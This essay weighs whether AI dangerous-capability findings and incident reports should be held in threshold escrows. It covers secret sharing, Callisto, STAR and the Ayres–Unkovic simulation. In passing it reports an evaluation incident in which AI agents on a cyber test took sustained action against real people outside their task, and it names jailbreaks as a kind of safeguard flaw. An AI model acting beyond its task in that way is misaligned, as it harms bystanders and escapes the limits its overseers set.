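# Threshold release of dangerous-capability findings: should AI incident reports stay sealed until several independent reports arrive?

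## How a report can stay sealed until enough others arrive

Threshold release is a rule for reports that people are afraid to make alone. A person encrypts a report and deposits it with an escrow, an intermediary that releases information only under conditions fixed in advance. The report stays sealed until a set number of other people have independently reported the same thing, and then the matching reports open together. Lawyers and cryptographers developed the idea for victims of repeat offenders, especially in cases of sexual harassment and assault. A similar fear of reporting first exists in artificial intelligence, where the person who discovers that a system is dangerous may work for the company that built it.

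Suppose an evaluator, who tests AI models for dangerous abilities, finds that a new model gives serious help with cyberattacks. She can make a direct report, telling someone who can act on it now, or she can deposit the finding in an escrow. The escrow keeps matching reports sealed until their number reaches the report threshold, usually written m.

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a finding of this kind. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken through AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. Both succeeded in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off for the test. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Constantin (2026) reported the next day, in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the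 UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had issued its own public warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. AISI published based on its own tests. If the threshold for unsealing had been two matching reports (m = 2), the finding would have stayed encrypted until a second evaluator with access to the same models had run a comparable test and deposited a matching report.

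### Splitting a secret into shares

The cryptography dates from Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979), which starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, that takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist. Shamir instead used a curve to turn a number into n pieces, now called shares, so that any k of them can rebuild the number and k − 1 of them give no information about it. In an escrow, the number is normally the key to an encrypted file.

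For k = 2 the curve is a straight line, and the method rests on the fact that two points fix a line while one point does not. To share the secret 5:

1. Pick a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of shares, here 17. All arithmetic wraps round at 17, so that 17 counts as 0 and 18 as 1.
2. Pick a slope at random from 0 to 16. Say it comes out as 3. The line is y = 5 + 3x, and the secret is its height at x = 0.
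3. Read off the points at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). Give one to each holder and destroy the line.

Any two holders can now find the height at zero. For points (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) it is (y₁x₂ − y₂x₁) / (x₂ − x₁), calculated modulo 17:

- (1, 8) and (2, 11) give (16 − 11) / 1 = 5.
- (1, 8) and (3, 14) give (24 − 14) / 2 = 5.
- (2, 11) and (3, 14) give (33 − 28) / 1 = 5.

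A holder with only (1, 8) learns nothing about the secret. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 8, and if it were 12, the slope would have to be 13, since 12 + 13 = 25, which wraps to 8. Each of the 17 possible secrets goes with exactly one slope, and because the slope was random, all 17 remain equally likely. Without wrapping, in ordinary arithmetic with slopes of zero or more, this one share would rule out every secret above 8.

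A scheme that requires m shares replaces the line with a polynomial of degree m − 1 whose value at zero is the secret. Any m points determine the curve, but with only m − 1 points, every candidate secret still fits exactly one curve. For m = 3, the parabola y = 5 + 3x + 2x² gives the shares (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 15). When the shares are at x = 1, 2 and 3, the value at zero is 3y₁ − 3y₂ + y₃, which here is 30 − 6 + 15 = 39 and wraps to 5.

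### Counting custodians and counting reports

Shamir illustrates this with a company that signs its cheques with a secret digital key. Every executive carries a card with one share on it, and any three cards produce a signature, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. The executives are custodians of the key, and three is the custodian quorum, the number who must cooperate to open a record. An escrow with five custodians and a quorum of three can still open its files after losing two shares, and a thief who steals two shares learns nothing from them.

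The custodian threshold does not depend on how many reports have arrived. Three of the five custodians could open a file that holds a single report, or refuse to open fifty matching ones. Ordinary secret sharing does not provide a separate threshold for reports, because Shamir's scheme assumes one person who knows the secret and hands out the shares, and two evaluators at different organisations have no such person. Suppose the first evaluator uses the line above and deposits (1, 8), while the second chooses her own line, y = 9 + 6x, and deposits (2, 4). Combining the two points gives a secret of 12, which is the key to neither report.

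Strangers therefore need to arrive at the same line without talking to each other, which they can do by computing it from what they are reporting. Each finder fills in a matching label, a structured description such as the name of a model plus a type of danger. A fixed function turns the label into a secret and a slope, so everyone who enters the same label gets the same line. Each finder then deposits the point on that line whose x-coordinate comes from their identity, so filing twice adds no second point. *Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) uses this method in a reporting system for sexual assault, with the accused person's phone number, email or social-media address as the label.

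The technique also works at scale. *STAR* (Davidson, Genereux and colleagues, 2021) presents a version designed to let the browser company Brave collect usage data without seeing any value that only a few users had sent. The user's software derives an encryption key from the value, then sends the encrypted value, one share of the material behind the key, and a tag that is identical for identical values. The server groups messages by tag and can rebuild the key once a group is large enough. Users can attach further data that becomes readable at the same time, and the text of an AI report would go there. Processing a million messages took about 20 seconds, so computing time is no obstacle for an escrow that might receive a few dozen deposits a year.

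Guessing is a bigger problem. There are few leading models and few headings under which to file a danger, so whoever runs the escrow could compute the tag for every combination and see which ones had deposits. To block this, Davidson and colleagues add a second server, which mixes its own secret key into the calculation without access to the label. This protection works only as long as the two servers' operators do not collude. It also does not prevent probing, in which someone files false deposits to learn whether matching ones exist or to force them open. Davidson and colleagues regard attacks by fake users as unavoidable in any threshold system and leave the defence to identity checks.

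The other approach is to have the custodians count the reports. Trapp's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes a prototype that Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built in 2025 for Psst, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers. The whistleblower's device encrypts the report so that only the intended recipient can read it, then splits the encrypted text into fragments and spreads them over independent servers. Each server sees a label such as "Company Y, Fraud". When enough reports carry the same label, each server sends its fragments to the recipient, who needs fragments from a quorum of servers to reassemble a report. The design therefore has thresholds for both reports and servers, but its report threshold is weaker than STAR's, where the key cannot be rebuilt until enough people have contributed shares. Every fragment of a lone report exists from the first day, so the threshold depends on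 the servers not releasing fragments early. Colluding servers would still get only encrypted text, so opening a report early also takes the recipient's help. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) combines a majority of custodians with a report threshold that each reporter chooses.

Threshold release is already available to one group of AI finders, tech and government insiders. Psst opened its "safe" to them in January 2025, Time reported, and describes it as an information escrow for concerns "particularly regarding AI". It is simpler than the prototype because Psst leaves the company name and area of work unencrypted, and its lawyers hold the decryption key. No comparable escrow seems to exist for labs or evaluators, so we have to infer how one would work from designs made for other people.

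### What AI finders report, and to whom

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, separate issues, which are conditions in a system that could lead to harm, from incidents, which are events that caused harm or nearly did. They found no agreed definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025. Five kinds of report matter for an escrow:

- A dangerous-capability finding is evidence that a model can do something gravely harmful, like the Zero Energy result.
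- A safeguard flaw is a way round the protections a developer has put on a model, for instance a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer what it should refuse.
- A misuse pattern is a sign, often in a lab's own usage records, that people are using a model to do harm.
- An incident is an event with actual or narrowly avoided harm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recalls one of its own, in which AI agents on a cyber test took sustained action against real people, outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations afterwards.
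- An employee's allegation is an insider's claim that the employer is hiding or mishandling a danger. Wei and Heim leave whistleblowing out of their framework.

The distinction between conditions and events also applies to escrows. Anyone with access to a model can find its flaw again next month and file a second report, but only the people who witnessed an event can report it.

Each possible recipient can do different things with a report. The developer can repair or withdraw the model. Other labs can check whether their own models have the same weakness, and a government can warn likely targets, as the NCSC did. The public can take precautions and put pressure on the company, but attackers also read whatever is published. A finder could therefore tell the developer today and seal only the version meant for publication.

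The most familiar reason for sealing a report is to protect the person who files it from retaliation. In May 2024 it became public that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign sweeping promises not to criticise the company or else lose equity they had already earned (Bullock and Arnold 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*). OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. An insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies* expected official reporting channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

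Companies have commercial secrets to protect. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls for ways to share incident details with trusted peers without exposing proprietary information about models. Finders can also face legal risk. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) gives the example of a model that can infer classified nuclear information, where the person who prompted it might face criminal penalties for receiving the answer. In other cases, such as the design of a controlled drug, the only way to confirm the capability is to commit a crime. The same paper warns that finders without a trusted channel may publish too early and point malicious actors to the capability.

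Only some of these motives support a threshold. Waiting for other reports helps against retaliation, because an employer finds it harder to single out one of five accusers than to punish the only one. It may also help a lab that is embarrassed to be the first to admit its product was misused. But a second report does not make the first finder's experiment legal or the instructions for an attack safer to publish. Reports that involve trade secrets, legal exposure or hazardous details need a recipient who will keep them confidential, and a single report can go to such a recipient at once.

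### Four tests

Threshold release was made to solve the first-mover disadvantage, which is the extra burden on whoever reports first and perhaps alone. A lab employee plainly faces it. AISI, however, put its own name on the Zero Energy result, and it is hard to see what a second evaluator would have protected AISI from.

Unless several finders see the same thing, the escrow fills with unmatched deposits, which never open. Few organisations get to test a model before its release, and those that do often work together. In July 2026, for example, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI examined the same Chinese model and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Because they did this jointly, an escrow would have received either one report or two that were not independent.

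Reports about AI dangers are hard to match because a danger has no identifier like a phone number, which is the same whoever types it in. Two people may label the same danger differently, and labels that differ by even one character produce unrelated lines. Broad labels avoid this problem but can match reports about different concerns. In the prototype described in the Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst*, reports match if they name the same company and the same type of issue, and "AI safety" is one of the types. An engineer worried about cyberattacks and a colleague worried about rushed testing would therefore unseal each other's reports.

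Defenders may have only months between the discovery of a dangerous capability in a closed model and its arrival in an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run and nobody can recall. A sealed deposit uses up that time. In 2026 AISI compared the cyber skills of leading models with those of open-weight models and found DeepSeek's V4-Pro on a par with Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that the comparison does not predict how soon open models will repeat the latest jumps. An escrow can allow a single deposit to be opened immediately when the danger is grave or imminent. But the custodians cannot read the deposits, so the depositor would have to declare the emergency, and a depositor who already thinks the matter that urgent could have reported it directly.

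## Ayres and Unkovic's allegation escrow, and when it loses more reports than it gains

The rule that sealed reports should be released once two of them match comes from *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012), a law-review article about sexual harassment. Ayres and Unkovic proposed an independent escrow for students' complaints against professors. They hoped to bring in complaints that victims would otherwise have kept to themselves. They also saw that the escrow would hold back some complaints that victims would otherwise have made openly, and they built a model to compare the two effects.

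### Why the first accuser holds back

When a lone student accuses a professor without other evidence, the university has to choose between her account and the professor's. The professor can call her a liar, and she cannot be sure that other victims exist or would support her. A second accuser takes less risk because the university would have to disbelieve two people. Some victims also wait because they are unsure whether what happened to them, such as a hug that went on too long, counts as harassment. They would be surer if they knew others had objected to the same behaviour. This is the first-mover disadvantage. If every victim waits for someone else to report first, a repeat harasser can go unreported for years.

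The escrow removes the order of reports by opening deposits together, even if they arrive years apart. A student who makes a deposit therefore does not know whether she is the first or whether her deposit will open someone else's. Ayres and Unkovic describe the result as "informationally equivalent to simultaneous claims".

When accusations arrive in a wave, people often suspect that the later ones copy the first, and the seal helps with this too. An accuser can borrow details from a public complaint, or honestly reinterpret her own memories in light of it, but she cannot copy a sealed complaint she does not know about. Two sealed accounts of the same unusual behaviour should be better evidence than two public ones if the depositors have not talked to each other. Ayres and Unkovic concede that collusion may be a bigger risk in an escrow than among open complaints. They suggest that investigators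 look for signs of independence, such as depositors who attended the university in different years and live in different cities. Joint work such as AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 would not show that independence.

### The simulation

In the first of the model's three stages, each professor at a university harasses between zero and four students. Each victim then complains directly, deposits a complaint or stays silent, without knowing what the others do. The university opens an investigation if anyone complains directly, or if the number of deposits against one professor reaches the report threshold m. In the last stage, victims who stayed silent can add their complaints to an investigation that has become public.

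Ayres and Unkovic needed a number for each of these choices. Their main example uses the following:

- Out of every 100 professors, 13 are harassers. One of them harasses a single student, three harass two students, three harass three, and six harass four.
- Without an escrow, 10% of victims complain directly. Call this share d.
- When an escrow is available, 5% of those direct complainants use it instead. Call this diverted share a.
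- The escrow also attracts 15% of the victims who would have stayed silent. Call this share s.
- Of the victims who stay silent, 20% come forward after someone else's complaint becomes public.
- The report threshold is m = 2.

If a professor has two victims and there is no escrow, each victim has a 90% chance of not complaining, so the chance of an investigation is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. With the escrow, each victim's chance of complaining directly drops to 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5%, and her chance of making a deposit is 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 14%. The university investigates if at least one victim complains directly (probability 1 − 0.905²) or if both make deposits (probability 0.14²), so the chance of an investigation rises to 1 − 0.905² + 0.14² = 20.1%.

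The same calculation for the other professors gives these results:

| Victims per harasser | Investigated without escrow | Investigated with escrow | Deposits left unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 20.1% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 30.7% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 40.7% | 63.6% |
| Average harasser | 27.3% | 31.2% | 74.0% |

The average harasser's chance of being investigated rises by about a seventh, and investigations rest on slightly more evidence, averaging 1.71 complaints instead of 1.58. Yet about three quarters of the complaints placed in escrow stay sealed. Some of these are not losses, because another victim has reported the same professor directly. A harasser with only one victim is safer than before, because a complaint against him that goes into escrow can never be matched.

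For a professor with two victims, the escrow changes the outcome in only two situations. It gains an investigation when both victims would have stayed silent and both make deposits instead, which has probability (0.90 × 0.15)² = 1.82%. It loses one when a victim who would have complained makes a deposit and the other victim does nothing. That has probability 2 × (0.10 × 0.05) × (0.90 × 0.85) = 0.77%. In symbols, the escrow increases investigations when

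s²(1 − d) > 2ad(1 − s).

The share s is squared because the escrow must persuade two silent people to report in order to gain a case, but can lose one by diverting a single willing complainant. With a at 5% and s at 15%, gains and losses are equal when d, the share of victims who would complain openly, is about 21%. Above that, an escrow for pairs of victims loses more cases than it gains.

Ayres and Unkovic show this reversal by raising d to 70% and keeping the other numbers fixed. The average harasser's chance of facing an investigation then falls from 94.6% to 93.8%. They also vary d and a together across 81 combinations. When only 5% of victims would complain directly, the escrow helps even if it diverts 45% of them. When 10% would, it stops helping once it diverts about 30%, and when 20% would, it does harm even if it diverts only 15%.

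Raising the report threshold to three leaves 97.1% of deposits unmatched and lowers the chance of an investigation to about 26.5%, which is lower than with no escrow. A higher threshold might reassure more victims and so attract more deposits, but about 36% of silent victims, instead of 15%, would have to use the escrow to make up the difference. After trying hundreds of combinations, Ayres and Unkovic concluded that a threshold of two is likely to do better than any higher one.

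These numbers illustrate how the effects trade off but cannot predict what a real escrow would do. Ayres and Unkovic got their inputs by informally asking professors and students what seemed plausible. The 10% figure has some support, since a survey they cite found that 7% of harassed students had told a school employee. In the model, nobody makes a false complaint, and harassers behave the same with or without the escrow. But a harasser who knows that accusations add up has a reason to stop at one victim. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020) analyses this response. He would hurt fewer people, but his one victim's complaint would stay in the escrow because there would be no other victim to file a matching one.

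### Choosing the rules

The escrow could let each depositor choose her own threshold, as a later design by Arun and colleagues does. Suppose five people deposit complaints against the same professor, with thresholds of 4, 99, 2, 3 and 4, in that order. The third deposit opens nothing, even though its threshold is two, because nobody else has accepted a group of two. The fourth opens nothing either. The fifth opens four of the complaints, because four people have now accepted a group of four or fewer, and the complaint with a threshold of 99 stays sealed. Ayres and Unkovic prefer one fixed threshold. They doubt that depositors would understand why a complaint stayed sealed after its threshold had apparently been met, and they expect personal thresholds to produce fewer investigations.

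Ayres and Unkovic want depositors to be able to convert a deposit into a direct report at any time. Writing the complaint down may give a victim the confidence to pursue it alone, and the escrow could warn her when the legal deadline for a claim is near. An AI escrow could send a similar reminder when a developer announces a model's release date. The simulation leaves out these conversions, so it overstates the losses to the extent that depositors make them.

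If depositors could withdraw at will, probing would carry almost no risk. Ayres and Unkovic therefore lean slightly towards locking deposits for one or two years, though they admit this may put off some honest depositors. To discourage probing, they would also send matched complaints straight to the authorities instead of introducing the depositors to each other and letting them decide.

The escrow could publish how many deposits it holds. This would show victims that others use the system, and might deter some harassers. But the count must cover a group large enough to hide who made each deposit. If a professor harasses a student at Yale Law School and the school's count rises by one shortly afterward, he may be able to work out who made the deposit. He could infer very little from the same rise in a count for all of Yale. Ayres and Unkovic therefore suggest publishing totals for large institutions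 on fixed dates. Most AI labs' safety teams are closer in size to the law school than to the university, and a count for "deposits about unreleased models at company Y" could expose the only team that had tested one.

Ayres and Unkovic also want the escrow's staff to read deposits and have discretion to hold back any they judge to be in bad faith or too thin. Staff would have to decide whether two complaints are similar enough to open together. If one student reports that a professor demanded sex in return for a grade, and another reports crude jokes in his lectures, opening both would leave the first student almost as exposed as if she had complained alone. The same could happen with two deposits about one AI model, if one contained evidence of serious help with a biological weapon and the other contained a mildly improper answer about chemistry. Psst's lawyers could apply this check, but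 the operators of an encrypted escrow built on STAR could not.

### How an escrow changes the weight of a report

Once an escrow exists, people may ask why an accuser has no match. Ayres and Unkovic worry that authorities would take lone complaints less seriously and that, in the extreme, a harasser could become immune until a second person accused him. They expect the damage to be limited because universities already distrust unsupported accusations. That reasoning does not apply to AI findings, since AISI's Zero Energy result did not need corroboration to count. If developers began treating one evaluator's finding as provisional until another evaluator matched it, they would gain an excuse for delay that they do not have now.

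Matched reports can also become less credible. Lee and Suen (2020), in *Credibility of Crime Allegations*, built a model that includes false accusers, whom the 2012 simulation left out. The model assumes that reporting openly is burdensome and that neither true victims nor false accusers have hard evidence. A true victim has more reason to expect that the accused has hurt someone else, who will back her up. True victims are therefore more willing to speak first, which makes speaking first a sign of honesty.

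The escrow removes that sign because a deposit has almost no consequences for the accuser unless it finds a match, so true and false accusers alike deposit at once. In one of Lee and Suen's numerical examples, two prompt open reports are about eight times as likely when the accused is guilty as when he is innocent, while two escrowed reports are only three times as likely. If the authorities require stronger evidence than that, even two matched deposits achieve nothing, and victims have no reason to make them. The result assumes that everyone must use the escrow. It also leaves out copycats who invent details after hearing an earlier complaint, the problem sealing was meant to solve.

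For AI, this loss of credibility mainly affects allegations that rest on someone's word, such as an employee's account of a meeting. A report of a jailbreak or dangerous capability usually includes a transcript or a test that someone else can run, so the recipient can check the claim directly instead of judging it by the finder's willingness to go first.

### What the conditions imply for AI

Ayres and Unkovic, who wrote nothing about AI, expect an escrow to do more good than harm when much wrongdoing goes unreported, many wrongdoers are repeat offenders, and few complaints are false. They would also let the accused deposit their own accounts of events, so that no one has to answer a detailed record from memory years later.

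Of the conditions for an escrow to help, underreporting is the hardest for professional evaluators to meet. When d is close to 100%, as it seems to be for AISI, the escrow has almost no silent finders to persuade to report, so it can only delay or lose reports. In this respect, lab employees are much more like the students in the simulation.

Diversion could also work differently in a company, where lawyers could make the escrow the default for every finding. The 5% in the simulation represents individual victims who change their minds. Suppose two labs notice the same pattern of misuse, and each independently has a 50% chance of reporting it openly. The chance that at least one does is 75%. If both labs replace open reports with deposits, and the escrow also attracts 15% of the findings they would have kept quiet, each has a 57.5% chance of making a deposit. Outsiders learn of the misuse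 only if both labs make deposits, and the chance of that is 33%. A lab could also cite its deposit as proof that it had reported the misuse.

Reporting as a group must also be safer than reporting alone. Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, studies public statements that reveal their signatories' names only when enough people have signed. In his model, this arrangement beats speaking openly only if each additional name lowers the risk to the others; otherwise it just adds the trouble of signing. The threshold must also be within reach. Finally, there must be some people who will sign whatever the rest do, and who can reach the threshold by themselves when conditions are good. Cashman notes that a different model is needed where one report is enough, because people may then leave the job to someone else. One report is more likely to be enough when it is a reproducible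 demonstration that a model can carry out a cyberattack than when it is an accusation of harassment.

Other methods can reduce the fear of reporting without waiting for a match. In a survey experiment on workplace harassment summarised by Columbia Business School, researchers randomly changed some "no" answers to "yes", so that a recorded "yes" did not prove that the worker had complained. Reports of sexual harassment rose by 269%. This method could measure how many lab employees have seen someone hide a safety problem, but it could not convey the details needed to fix it.

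The condition about repeat offenders matters because it determines how many people could report. In the simulation, a professor who harasses four students creates four possible depositors. One decision to skip a safety test could also create four if four engineers witnessed it, so an escrow can work even if the AI wrongdoing happens only once. But if only one lab has logs of a misuse campaign, a deposit about it has no chance of a match, like the lone victim's complaint.

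Even when several people witness a problem, they may not all deposit reports. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, argues that hospital staff hesitate to support a colleague's report because giving evidence exposes their own conduct to scrutiny. Engineers who had approved the launch of a dangerous model would have the same reason to keep quiet, and an escrow would not remove it, since a match would reveal their names. Arun and colleagues add that one victim's trust in an escrow is not enough if the others do not share it. Because any AI finding has only a few witnesses, one person who distrusts the escrow or uses a different one could leave every deposit unmatched.

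Ayres and Unkovic also consider drug side effects, which resemble the harms that AI users might report. Doctors and patients often don't report a bad reaction because they fear blame for prescribing or taking the drug wrongly. An escrow might reassure them, but it would need a far higher threshold, perhaps around 10,000 reports. The US Food and Drug Administration had received that many about the diabetes drug Avandia when physicians began to raise concerns publicly. Such a threshold can work for a medicine that millions of people take, but reports of a rare, catastrophic AI failure would never reach it, because only a handful of people might see the failure once.

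## Callisto: a sexual-assault reporting system that opens records on the second match

Callisto, an American nonprofit founded in 2011, turned the allegation escrow into a service that students could use. From 2015, its first version, Callisto Campus, let students keep a private, dated record of an assault, send it to their university, or have the university receive it only if another student named the same person. In 2018 Callisto designed a second version that also served people outside universities. The protocol by Rajan and colleagues is part of this second version, which sets the report threshold at two and sends matched records to a lawyer. Callisto had surveyed more than 200 survivors of campus assault, and most felt reporting was not worth it unless they knew of another victim.

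### From a phone number to a key

Callisto derives the encryption key from the perpetrator's phone number, email address or social-media address. A computer can try every phone number in a country, so Callisto, like STAR, has a separate key server mix its own secret into the calculation without receiving the number. This method, called an oblivious pseudorandom function, produces output that looks random but is always the same for the same input.

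A common way to do this uses powers. In this example the numbers are tiny, and each result is the remainder after dividing by 23. The user's computer converts the phone number into 2, raises it to a random power, say 3, and sends the result, 8, to the key server. The server raises 8 to its own secret power, 7, and returns 12. The computer then raises 12 to the power 4, which cancels its own random power, and gets 13. (Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, and 3 × 4 is one more than 11.) This is the same result as raising 2 directly to the server's secret power, 2⁷, but the server received only 8, which could have come from any phone number. A second user who names the same person will pick a different random power and still get 13.

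The user's computer does the rest:

1. It expands the result into three long numbers, which are a slope, a secret and a tag. The slope and the secret define a line, as in Shamir's scheme.
2. It finds the point on the line whose x-coordinate is a scrambled form of the user's account ID.
3. It encrypts the report with a fresh random key, then encrypts that key with the secret.
4. It seals the point and the encrypted key in a package that only the lawyer's private key can open, and sends everything to a database, with the tag left readable.

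The database periodically checks for equal tags. When two tags match, lawyers open both packages, draw the line through the two points and recover the secret, which unlocks each report's random key.

A user who names the same person twice still supplies only one point, so the record stays sealed. But each account has its own point, so a person with two accounts can supply two. Callisto limited the 2018 version to people it had invited, and a later version to people with a university email address. Users could change or delete their records at any time, whereas Ayres and Unkovic had leaned towards locking deposits to discourage probing.

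### What a correct guess opens

The line protects a lone report less than it would in Shamir's scheme, where the slope is random. Callisto derives both the slope and the secret from the identifier, so any user who enters a person's phone number gets both, along with the tag, without needing anyone else's point.

If such a user also has a stolen copy of the database, they can use the tag to check whether anyone has reported that person. They still can't read the report, because the encrypted key is inside the lawyer's package. But a lawyer with the same copy could open the package. If she correctly guessed whom a lone record named and sent that guess through the key server, she could compute the secret and read the report even though no second report had arrived.

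Rajan and colleagues argue that even the lawyer cannot decrypt an unmatched record, because the package does not contain enough to construct the secret. However, a lawyer who also guesses the perpetrator correctly could decrypt it. They do warn that anyone who obtained the key server's secret could unmask records by trying every possible perpetrator, so they split that secret between two servers with different administrators. This makes the secret harder to steal, but it does not stop a user from submitting guesses in the normal way. The servers also limit how many queries they answer, which can hinder someone who has to try millions of phone numbers but not someone who wants to check one name. Rajan and colleagues also considered splitting the lawyer's private key so that nobody could open the packages alone.

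### Why a lawyer receives the match

A person accused of assault might sue and demand Callisto's records. A subpoena (a legal order to produce evidence) could force any employee who had a key to decrypt them. Callisto therefore gave no employee a key to identifying details. It gave the keys to outside lawyers, called Legal Options Counselors, and users submitted their records to get legal advice. Callisto expected attorney–client privilege, which shields such communications from disclosure, to cover the records once a lawyer could read them. The staff attorney who assigned cases could see only the user's state, the type of misconduct and the industry of the accused.

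Callisto also wanted to be unable to tell a court what a particular person had done on the site, so it labelled each account with a scrambled combination of the user's email address and a four-digit PIN. But someone who had the stored labels and knew a user's email address could find that user's account by trying all 10,000 possible PINs.

After a match, a lawyer reviewed the records before contacting anyone. The check mattered because assailants often entered their own social-media details into the matching system, according to Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026). The lawyer then spoke to each user separately, and the users decided whether to meet, report the assailant or do nothing. The system did not automatically notify the police or a university of a match.

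An AI lab employee might want a match to lead to a confidential conversation with a lawyer, since she needs legal advice before she accuses her employer. For two evaluators with matching evidence of a dangerous capability, this step would add another delay. Each would be talking confidentially with a lawyer while the developer who could repair the model might still know nothing about the problem.

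### What deployment showed

The best figures come from the older Callisto Campus, which sent matches to universities. According to Callisto's *2017-2018 Academic Year Report*, 12 colleges and a theatre company used it, and 162,000 students had access. Students put 30.1% of their completed records into the matching escrow and sent 13.7% directly to their university. Of the records in the escrow, 10% had matched since 2015, and the share for 2017–18 was 15%. Arun and colleagues combined the two figures as "10-15%" in their conference slides.

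At least 85% of deposits were therefore still unmatched, compared with 74% in Ayres and Unkovic's main simulation. Some would have matched later, and others were about people with only one victim. Low use must also have prevented some matches, because a second victim who never visits the site cannot complete a match. Only 9.1% of undergraduates with access had visited the site by 2018, and in that academic year the share ranged from 1.5% at one campus to 35% at another.

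Callisto also found that survivors who visited the site were six times as likely to report to their university or the police as those who did not. The site may not have caused the difference, because people choose whether to visit, and someone who looks up a reporting website is probably already thinking about reporting. The comparison also does not measure how many depositors would have complained openly without an escrow, and whether Ayres and Unkovic's escrow gains or loses cases depends on that number.

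The report's average time to report, 11 months, is for college survivors in general, so it doesn't show whether Callisto led survivors to report sooner. For its own users, Callisto recorded only when the assaults had happened. Of these, 52% happened during the same school year and another 27% during the year before.

The 2018 protocol was in use by January 2019, when Callisto's technology chief, Anjana Rajan, said in a talk that the new escrow had recently launched. By mid-2022 more than half a million students on 38 campuses had access to Callisto's tools, according to Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault*. In October 2023 the service, by then called Callisto Vault, opened to anyone in the United States with a university email address. Callisto's *Our Impact* mentions accounts in 49 states and some matches among three or more survivors, but it gives no match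 rate, so there is no good basis for saying whether the encrypted national version matched a larger share of deposits than the campus one.

A student's account published by Callisto in 2024 shows both the benefit and the delay. Her partner assaulted her in February 2022, and she could not bring herself to report him alone. Nearly two years later, Callisto's national service became available at her college and she made a deposit, which matched within months. She then learned of several other victims on her campus, and they brought a case together. The case was still open when she wrote, more than two and a half years after the assault. Most of the delay came before her deposit, and without the escrow she might never have reported. But even the months between deposit and match would be a long time to leave a dangerous AI model unfixed.

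Encryption also caused a practical problem. Callisto's chief executive told Arrieta and Crivellini Eger that people had uploaded terabytes of data to drive up its costs, so Callisto stopped accepting attachments. An AI escrow could hardly refuse them, because findings usually come with transcripts and logs. It would have to cap the size of deposits, since its operator could not read the files to separate evidence from junk.

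Money was the bigger problem. In September 2024 Callisto (2024) stopped creating new accounts and said it needed $1 million to survive another year. If it dissolved and no partner took over the technology, it would have to delete its data. Donations saved it within two months, and it reopened the matching system. But Ryan (2026), a member of Callisto's board, wrote in *On Cornell, the culture of impunity, a solution that worked* that the portal had shut down earlier in 2026, when 21 million people were eligible to use it. By 28 October the board had begun to close the organisation, which would disappear unless it received major funding within a month.

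An escrow has to last for years because a deposit may wait that long for a match. In 2024 Callisto promised users time to download their private incident logs before any deletion, but a downloaded log cannot be matched with other reports. The operators of an AI escrow would need to decide in advance whether, if it closed, unmatched deposits would pass to a successor, return to their depositors or go to someone who could act on them.

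### Writing a label for an AI finding

In place of a phone number, an AI escrow could use a label with three fields: the model version, the capability domain and the severity. Consider three deposits about an invented model called Orion 4:

| Depositor | What the model did | Version | Domain | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | Broke into a simulated company network by combining software flaws | 4.0 | Network intrusion | Critical |
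| Evaluator B | Found and combined similar flaws to enter a simulated hospital network | 4.1 | Exploit development | High |
| Evaluator C | Wrote fraudulent emails that fooled most test subjects | 4.1 | Social engineering | High |

Evaluators A and B have found the same ability, and their reports should open together. But all three fields differ, so exact matching keeps both reports sealed. If the escrow shortens the label to "Orion 4, cyber", A and B match, but both also match C. If C deposits before B, A's evidence of a network break-in opens because it matched a report about emails.

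All of these disagreements can arise between careful people. Two evaluators who had each tested one of the OpenAI models that solved Zero Energy would have entered different versions. Breaking into a network usually involves exploiting software flaws, so A and B both chose a reasonable domain. Severity depends on judgement even when it is expressed as a number. Arun and colleagues, for example, suggest sorting fraud reports into bands divided at $1,000 and $1 million. If two employees estimated the same fraud at $900,000 and $1.1 million, their reports would fall into different bands and never match.

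If two finders have an 80% chance of agreeing on each of the three fields, independently of the other fields, they agree on all three only 51% of the time (0.8³), so the escrow would miss about half of the true pairs even if every finder made a deposit.

Callisto reduced the same problem by accepting several identifiers for one person and matching records that shared any one of them. If one victim entered the accused's email address and phone number, and another entered only the phone number, their records still matched. The fields of an AI label cannot work this way. A phone number is enough to identify the accused, but matching on "Orion 4.1" alone would join every complaint about that model, and matching on "high severity" alone would join reports about different companies.

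Depositors could instead file under every label that might fit. Evaluator A might choose both versions, two domains and two severities, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 labels. A's report would then match B's, but there would also be more accidental matches with other people's reports.

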